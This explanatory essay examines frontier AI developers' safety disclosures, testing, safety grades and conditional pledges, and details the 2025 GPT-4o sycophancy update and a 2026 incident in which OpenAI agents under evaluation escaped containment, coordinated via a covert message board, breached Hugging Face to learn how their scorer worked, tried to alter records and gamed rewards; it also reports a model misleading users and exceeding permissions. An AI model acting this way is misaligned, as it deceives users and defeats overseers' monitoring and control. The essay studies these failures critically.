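Frontier developers choose what to reveal about their safety work. The broadest comparison of that work is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, studied public documents and sent nine companies a questionnaire. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied. xAI, France's Mistral and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not.

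### Staff and computing power

The institute asked how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". Its team works on immediate product safety, such as blocking jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving their sizes. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, but xAI may have staff it hasn't disclosed.

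Developers reveal even less about computing power. In July 2023, however, OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people, and pledged it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. Both of the team's leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and never provided anything close to 20%.

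The promise was also smaller than it sounded. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. It would have owed the team 20 units over four years, or an average of 5 a year. If the company later used 400 units a year, it could have kept the promise by giving the team 1.25% of that computing power. The pledge had no yearly schedule, so outsiders couldn't have told after ten months whether OpenAI was behind.

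Anthropic's safety framework once specified a more modest figure, 1% of computing power, for drawing out a model's full abilities during testing. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company replaced this in October 2024 with a general requirement to match the effort that attackers might make, because specific methods can become outdated. The new rule may be more sensible, but it is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic's prospectus doesn't make checking easier, because its computing figure combines training, research and internal use.

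### Time and access for outside testers

Companies disclose more about outside testing. The table covers the models that the Future of Life Institute examined, apart from Mistral's.

| Developer and model | Outside testers | Most open access | Longest continuous access | Tests before or after broad internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | UK and US government institutes, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular | Version without trained refusals | 2–3 weeks | After |
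| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK government institute | Unreleased version, with its full reasoning | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Safety filters off | 2–3 weeks | Not disclosed |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo Research, Irregular, Scale AI and others | Version without trained refusals | Not disclosed | Before |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
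| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None | None | None | None |
| DeepSeek, V4 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Testers need enough time and a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, because refusals can hide a dangerous capability. OpenAI said it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer before its release in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the tests, that OpenAI was giving some testers days for work that had once taken months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Less time therefore doesn't necessarily mean fewer tests, but automation does little to help with studies with human participants.

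The most direct way to find out whether a model helps people make a biological weapon is a controlled trial, in which some participants do related laboratory work with the model and others without it. Anthropic (2026) supported a large trial of this kind, but says such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Rapid releases can therefore make testing worse even without budget cuts. The institute found no such trials for any of the nine flagship models, although Anthropic had run some on the previous Claude Opus.

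Requiring tests too often can also reduce their quality. Anthropic used to require a full round of evaluations at least every three months. In 2024 it extended the interval to six months because the schedule had led teams to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones.

OpenAI's outside testers finished only after many of its staff had started using GPT-5.5. By then a model may already be writing code and running programs inside the company, so it can pose some of its danger before release. OpenAI acknowledged this to the institute and said it monitors its internal coding agents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation.

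The companies also choose their testers and often pay them, as factories did in Gujarat before the auditing experiment. OpenAI and Google DeepMind say that pay never depends on the results. OpenAI decides what appears in its report, and testers need its approval to publish findings from pre-release testing. The evaluation group METR has published findings under this arrangement and said OpenAI's redactions didn't change its conclusions. METR declined to test GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked the capacity. The institute found no company that had commissioned an independent review of its own safety tests.

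### Late and missing safety reports

Developers usually publish test results in a "model card" or "system card". Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its card about three weeks later, saying the first version was experimental. OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1 because it didn't consider the model a frontier model. In both cases, how the company labelled the model determined when or whether it had to report.

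xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing its evaluation results. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, add that Grok 4's hacking ability exceeded thresholds in xAI's draft framework. xAI removed those thresholds from the final version a month later.

By mid-2026, xAI and the four other American developers in the index were publishing some test results on dangerous abilities. The Future of Life Institute found no published tests of DeepSeek's or Alibaba's flagship models for biological or chemical dangers. Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on a test of finding security flaws, but it presented the score as a measure of the model's abilities, not as part of a risk assessment.

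A company may have run safety tests without publishing a report. Chinese developers may also give their regulators information they don't publish. Z.ai said its written policy requires it to notify a regulator if a model exceeds its limit for unacceptable risk, while OpenAI said it had no such policy. Published reports also don't always describe the exact model that users get. Google DeepMind made minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final safety tests and didn't mention them in the model card.

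### How to read the safety grades

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI assessed the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100%, then weighted the scores by how important they judged each criterion to be. Identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process each counted for a quarter of the total. One researcher scored most of the criteria and another scored governance, then two more checked all the scores for consistency.

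The Future of Life Institute gave seven outside experts evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including testing, governance and harms that had already occurred. The experts graded developers in the areas they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades.

| Developer | Framework score, 2025 | AI Safety Index grade, July 2026 |
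|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C |
| Meta | 21% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | F |
| Z.ai | No framework | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | D− |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F |

The median framework score was 18%. A company that copied the best-scoring text on each criterion from the twelve frameworks would have scored 54%, so most could have improved a lot using existing text. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. They scored Anthropic's policy as it stood before its major revision in February 2026.

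Stelling and colleagues read only the companies' frameworks, so Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't measure what it does in practice. They note that a company might do more than it writes down or fail to do what it promises. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind because it described its threat scenarios and monitoring in more detail. In the index, which also counts testing and research, Google DeepMind scored well above Meta.

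The index looks at companies' practice in some areas. For example, xAI failed on current harms partly because of reports that people had used its chatbot to make sexual images of minors. But the institute had to assume that companies' official statements were true, and much of its evidence was about what they disclosed. The institute also gave companies credit for answering its questionnaire and for endorsing a statement it had organised against superintelligence, although these were only two of the 37 indicators.

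Small changes in grade mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, but its score of 2.28 was only 0.02 below the boundary, and the institute had added two indicators and a new reviewer since the previous edition. The institute says it wants to use reputational pressure to counteract competition. That could work, but companies can raise either score most easily by writing a better document.

### Promises that depend on rivals

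When OpenAI revised its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, in April 2025, it wrote that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "more protective".

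One reasonable argument for such a clause is that blocking criminals at OpenAI may prevent little harm if they can already get dangerous help from a rival's model. But this argument can mislead when several companies use it. If five companies each weaken their safeguards because doing so adds only one percentage point to the chance of a disaster, each might honestly call its own contribution small, yet together they add about five points. Each company would also profit from judging its own case leniently.

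Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. Reviewers for the institute's index later argued that such conditions encourage a race to the bottom. The requirement to stay more protective limits this, because two companies that both follow it can't keep undercutting each other. However, the least careful company can still lead the others to lower their safeguards to just above its own level. OpenAI may change the clause, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

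Anthropic went further in February 2026 with a policy that separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry-wide measures, it wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Versions between the two already allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

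Anthropic's main reason was that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It admitted this hadn't happened yet. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

Anthropic gave other reasons too. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but some models came close to a threshold without clearly crossing it. Governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Some of the strongest security measures might be impossible without government help. Anthropic said it could have defined the future requirements to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

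The current version, from July 2026, retains some conditional promises to delay. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it says it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has "a significant lead". This closely resembles Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which the size of the leader's lead limits how careful it can be without falling behind.

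Anthropic will also delay to match its rivals' safeguards if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a similar model has contained the risk. This promise doesn't apply if even one of them hasn't. If each of five rivals independently had an 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five did would be 33%. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but doesn't promise to.

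In exchange, the policy requires Anthropic to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and, for the most capable ones, to have outsiders review them. A reviewer for the institute's index nevertheless thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that the companies retreated before governments had created a durable alternative.

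Both critics and defenders of Anthropic's new promises can find support in the race models. Anthropic has given up some of the influence that a believable promise to slow down can have on rivals, but its new promises roughly match the conditional restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's models. This restraint requires companies to know a lot about each other's safeguards. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that companies may avoid sharing such information or agreeing to a joint pause for fear of breaking US competition law, even where that fear is unfounded.

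### Why timing proves little

When a company weakens its policy soon after a rival releases a strong model, the timing alone is little evidence that the release caused the change, because some rival has nearly always just released something. If important launches happen at random, once every three weeks on average, about half of all policy changes will fall within two weeks after one, even if launches have no influence on policy.

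Anthropic revised its policy in the same month that it raised $30 billion and was in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. Its difficulties with measurement and security might have led to a similar revision even if it had no rivals.

A company's stated reasons are better evidence of competition's influence than timing is. Anthropic and OpenAI both referred to competitors in writing, so competition at least shaped how they justified the changes. But competition sounds better than expense as a reason, so a company has an incentive to emphasise it. Internal documents from before the decision would help to distinguish between the two motives. So would a comparison with similar companies that faced less competition, although there are too few frontier developers for a good one.

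### Choosing models by leaderboard

Competition has a clearer effect on which version of a model companies release. On the website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into a ranking that developers often advertise. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Arena before it released Llama 4. A developer could test many versions this way and publish only the best result.

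This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. If random error typically moves a score by about 5 points, the best of 27 identical versions will appear about 10 points better than it is. Arena can correct the inflated score by collecting new votes after the release, but the developer will still have chosen the version that voters like most, which may not be the most accurate or the safest.

Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had received less than a third between them. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A 70% share is extreme, so the result doesn't show how much any company gained. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Arena replied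 that every developer could test models before release and that this testing helped developers learn what people wanted.

In April 2025 Meta advertised second place on Arena for an experimental version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation. The version that the public could download came 32nd when Arena tested it. Arena then tightened its rules, and it now adjusts its main ranking for length and formatting, which can win votes without making an answer better. But Arena has become a company that sells evaluations to the developers it ranks, which gives it a reason to keep them happy. Its rankings still affect safety assessments, because the Future of Life Institute used them to help decide which companies to grade.

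Developers also use benchmarks to make safety decisions, but these benchmarks are becoming less useful as models improve. Anthropic reported that the latest models had reached the top scores on nearly all its standard hacking exercises, so the exercises could no longer distinguish a strong model from a dangerous one. To decide whether Claude Opus 4.7 could automate AI research, Anthropic relied partly on the judgement of the executive responsible for its scaling policy. This may be better than relying on a benchmark that is now too easy, but outsiders can't repeat the assessment.

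### What staff shares reward

Many employees of frontier developers own shares, or rights to shares, that are worth far more than their salaries. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. By November 2026 investors valued it at $1.25 trillion. Shares that employees had kept could have more than doubled in value, depending on how many new shares the company had issued.

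Shares reward speed only indirectly, through the company's value. An employee with $4 million in shares gains $200,000 if a launch raises that value by 5%, but one engineer rarely determines whether that happens. The incentive to launch quickly is more collective, because a tester who asks for a delay may be asking every colleague to risk some of their own money. The incentive is stronger for senior executives, who have more influence over the share price. Shares can also encourage caution, since a scandal would lower their price.

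Holmström's concern that executives can sell their share options too soon also applies to other staff. Regular share sales and a stock market listing let staff sell before a hidden flaw causes harm. They also make it easier for staff to speak up, because those who have already sold some shares can better afford to lose their jobs.

Until 2024, departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after Vox reported it that May. It told the institute in 2026 that it now has only mutual non-disparagement agreements, and that its confidentiality rules don't prevent reports to regulators. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns.

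### When caution costs money and when it pays

Frontier developers sometimes accept a loss for safety. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software. The model could find thousands of unknown security flaws and write programs to exploit them, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Two months later, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Within days, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, citing national security.

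Outsiders can't easily calculate how much revenue the restriction on Mythos cost Anthropic. A two-month restriction is long for a company that earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old, but the publicity may have attracted customers, and Anthropic was short of computing power to serve them anyway. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that Mythos was much better at exploiting security flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. If Anthropic believed it had a similar lead over its rivals, it could wait two months without falling behind. The case therefore reveals little about what Anthropic would do if a rival's models were as capable as its own.

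Anthropic also tried to reduce Claude Opus 4.7's hacking ability during training, and lost a Pentagon contract for refusing to allow unrestricted use of its models. These decisions are harder to explain as a way of exploiting a lead.

OpenAI's framework affected the release of its GPT-6 Astra model. On 7 August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) followed on 18 August and described more urgent work on monitoring and containment. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) confirmed the level, which meant that Astra needed stronger safeguards before release. OpenAI released the model with a safety report (OpenAI, 2026) by the end of the month, less than eight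 weeks after the first announcement. The threshold clearly created extra work, but without OpenAI's original schedule, nobody can say how much it delayed the launch.

Safety can also help AI companies win customers. The accounting firm KPMG is making Claude available to more than 276,000 employees, according to Anthropic. A customer like that could lose clients if hidden instructions in a document led a model to reveal confidential accounts, so it has good reason to ask how well a model resists such attacks. A developer that can't answer may lose the contract. This kind of pressure makes companies more careful in Tsoy's model.

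Business customers have less reason to pay for safeguards against weapons development, and some are harmed by them. A filter that stops someone from making a virus can also block a vaccine researcher. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters, which recovers part of the lost business, but someone has to verify who they are.

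## Two OpenAI cases: the GPT-4o update and the 2026 agent incidents

OpenAI has explained two of its failures in unusual detail, and journalists and outside investigators have added to its accounts. In April 2025, the company released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. In July 2026, AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. An agent is a program in which a model carries out a long task with little human direction.

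### How a flattering update passed its tests

When OpenAI updates the model behind ChatGPT, its reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the April update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

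Engineers had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. An invented example shows how such changes can add up. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. Two separate changes each move 15% of the total weight from the main signal to user approval. The honest answer still scores higher after either change alone, by 0.755 to 0.73, but after both the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.76 to 0.71.

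OpenAI's standard tests on prepared questions generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. But the A/B test partly measured the same thing as the new reward, because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with users' preferences between pairs of answers and how much they used the model. A test that counts approval will favour a model that has learned to win approval, whether or not its answers have improved.

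OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it and some of its researchers were studying related problems. The checks that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

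Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times. They report that engineers made many versions of the April update and kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the answers of one version, known inside the company as HH, and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off.

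Accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI said its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, managers overruled a specific objection, not just a vague feeling.

OpenAI wrote that it went ahead with the launch "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and called this the wrong decision. Companies rarely admit so directly that they put a metric ahead of their staff's judgement.

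### Why OpenAI returned to another flattering version

OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April. Users complained immediately, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw it. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

The restored version, called GG, dated from late March, and OpenAI described it as more balanced than HH. But Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't restore an earlier version because it would have lost GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. OpenAI had established tests for those improvements but had not finished one for sycophancy.

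The return to GG may have mattered more than the original mistake of releasing HH. HH was public for only a few days, while GPT-4o remained the default model until August. Loud complaints quickly exposed the fault in HH, but a milder form of it could continue for months without causing a similar reaction.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, began talking with ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and took his own life in April. His parents later sued OpenAI. We can't tell from these cases how many people would have become ill without ChatGPT, or how much of the harm came from any one version.

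OpenAI knew how often people returned to ChatGPT but not how many of them were in trouble, because it wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation.

### Usage targets and "Code Orange"

Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. The decision was controversial because researchers had previously cared whether a demonstration was impressive, not whether people kept using it. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

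OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said that it builds ChatGPT to help people reach their goals, and that it tracks whether they return because this shows the product is useful. But people also return to things they feel unable to stop using. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), OpenAI surveyed more than 4,000 users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Loneliness may lead to heavy use as well as result from it, but in both cases higher usage doesn't show that people are better off.

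In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less flattering and which some users found cold. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told all staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four employees. He wrote that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo listed several goals, including a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year.

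A company can meet that kind of target without attracting anyone new. If 100 people each use its chatbot three days a week, it averages about 43 users a day. If the same people use it 3.15 days a week, the average rises 5%, to 45. One advantage of this measure over time spent is that it counts a person once a day, whether they talk for five minutes or five hours.

That October, Altman said OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems, so ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Users could choose its personality, and adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with it. OpenAI said it would ask a new council of outside experts how these conversations might affect people's well-being, so it announced the feature before it had their answer. But there is no evidence that OpenAI weakened a safety test to reach the 5% target.

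OpenAI's "code red" after Google released Gemini 3 fits the same pattern. It shows that a rival's success could quickly change what OpenAI's staff worked on, but it does not show that safety work was among the initiatives Altman told them to pause.

### Whether the promised checks held

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect measurements or testers' impressions and even if A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model first.

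Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT researchers also found it much better in simulated crises, but it still responded poorly when people said they felt addicted to chatbots. OpenAI said it had since made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

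Even a better model leaves many people at risk. In a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people, and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%, equivalent to about 1.2 million. These figures don't show how many of the cases ChatGPT caused.

At least eight states have since sued OpenAI, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026). The states allege that ChatGPT seems agreeable and compassionate while harming children and vulnerable people. OpenAI replied that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving the model.

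None of this shows whether the new checks would stop a launch. The best evidence would be OpenAI holding back a model because of its behaviour even though the model did well in other ways. OpenAI did this in September 2026, but only after a much more serious failure.

### What OpenAI monitored before the Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in happened during a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI runs such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs. It did run the safety test in this case, but without enough care.

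OpenAI watches its agents mainly through chain-of-thought monitoring, in which automated systems read the reasoning a model writes while it works. The table compares the monitoring's coverage before July, described in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), with its coverage in October, reported in Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

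| Activity | Before July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use of coding agents | Most use | Covered |
| Reinforcement learning of frontier models | Many runs | All runs |
| Evaluations of frontier models | Not the tests behind the break-in | All evaluations |

OpenAI said it had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and frontier training because it considered these the riskiest. In its technical report, OpenAI described the earlier monitoring more narrowly, as focused on coding rather than research, so it is somewhat unclear how much training it had monitored.

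The tests also ran without many of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products, because the company wanted to measure the models' full abilities. In later experiments, adding the instructions and controls from those products could make the models more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test. Removing the safeguards may have been necessary to measure the models accurately, but it made monitoring more important.

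Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that closely watching agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring". He isn't a neutral judge, since OpenAI's agents attacked his company, but OpenAI's own later analysis supports him. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its new system and found that the system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

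### Warnings that didn't stop the tests

OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice the problem. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a shared software service as an unofficial message board, and other cases of agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about related activity. On-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

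In early July the agents' activity caused an outage of the shared service. Security staff investigated, repaired the service and let the tests resume. OpenAI says the people leading the response didn't know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. Within days, agents had set up a new message board and regained access to the internet. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

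Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were the attackers until 20 July.

Missing monitors explain only part of this delay, since people had seen signs of trouble for weeks. Either the information didn't reach the people who could have stopped the tests, or those people didn't recognise its importance. Warnings about the Boeing 737 MAX also failed to reach the people who needed them, but in that case there is evidence that cost and schedule influenced what staff disclosed. In its published account, OpenAI doesn't explain why the staff on call let the test continue or say whether anyone was worried about the schedule.

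### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the incident. Three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to METR and Redwood Research (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages, and that about 700 of the agents had taken part in the attack.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports the investigators' finding that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many news reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the test answers. The agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems as intended, and most of their later effort went into getting the scorer to accept those answers as legitimate. They also tried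 to alter the records of what they had done.

The attack was cheating, but it didn't improve the agents' scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had reached its answer.

OpenAI investigated and traced some of this behaviour to training. Agents had sometimes earned rewards after getting round a task's limits, which made them more likely to do so again. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. This is a form of Goodhart's law inside the training process, because the reward depended only on the result and not on the method.

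Impossible tasks made the problem worse. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also let some agents run for far longer than customers can run them. The agents got no reward for admitting defeat, so they had an incentive to keep trying riskier methods.

OpenAI chose the investigators and set the period they examined, 7 to 13 July. They looked only briefly, if at all, at the earlier training incidents and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. However, they received about 1,300 records of the agents' work, including the raw reasoning, and said that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They studied how the agents behaved, so their findings are of little help in judging whether budgets or deadlines had affected OpenAI's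 precautions.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI also isolated tests more strictly from the internet and from one another, and expanded its monitoring. It estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

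The company is also defining which problems staff must report, which teams must respond, and who can stop or restart a test. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. In June, by contrast, the staff on call let the test continue.

Some training now rewards the method as well as the result. OpenAI is expanding its use of scorers that assess how a model completed a task and reward it for stopping safely when the task is broken. This resembles adding process accountability to outcome accountability, though a model may also learn to make its methods look acceptable.

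A smaller incident soon tested the new arrangements. On 20 September a model in training got round its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the training run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI had become much faster at noticing problems, but if this alert was in the most serious category, it still stopped the run later than its rule allowed.

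### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model wrote better than its predecessor and was less likely to give up on hard tasks, but it sometimes misled users about what it had done or continued beyond what they had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

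The trade-off is a kind of multitask problem. Users can easily see whether an agent finished a job, but not whether it stayed within its permissions. Training that rewards persistence can therefore make a model seem more useful while making it harder to control.

This is the best evidence that OpenAI's 2025 promise had some effect, since OpenAI blocked a launch over the model's behaviour despite improvements elsewhere. But the decision doesn't show that testers' unease alone would now stop the launch of a popular model. The 2025 objection came from testers' impressions, while in 2026 OpenAI had test results showing deception and was under intense public scrutiny after the break-in.

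OpenAI didn't lose all its work either. It hoped to reuse the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, and by December it had published safety reports for GPT-6.2. Those reports cover the faults that stopped GPT-6.1, including misleading users and exceeding permissions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that tests for such faults are only proxies for how a model will behave in use. Models that did better in one set of tests also tended to behave better in real use, but a model that recognises a test may act differently in it.

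The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model that OpenAI did release, was more likely than the older GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 therefore shows that it enforced a limit, but not that the limit was strict enough.

### Robinson's criticism of learning by release

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. He resigned in the autumn of 2026. In an October essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI wasn't taking enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next", according to Reuters' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*.

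Robinson mainly criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. He argued that this makes periodic failures inevitable, and that the failures will become more dangerous as models improve. He wanted AI companies to learn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and to develop better ways of ensuring that models behave safely before building much more capable ones.

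OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. The training pause and the decision on GPT-6.1 support the second claim, but the break-in is evidence against the first, at least for July.

Releasing a model and learning from public use works best when a failure is obvious, limited and easy to reverse. After the GPT-4o update, public use exposed HH's flattery within two days, although OpenAI's tests had missed it. It was much slower to expose the harm that milder flattery might do to a small number of vulnerable people.

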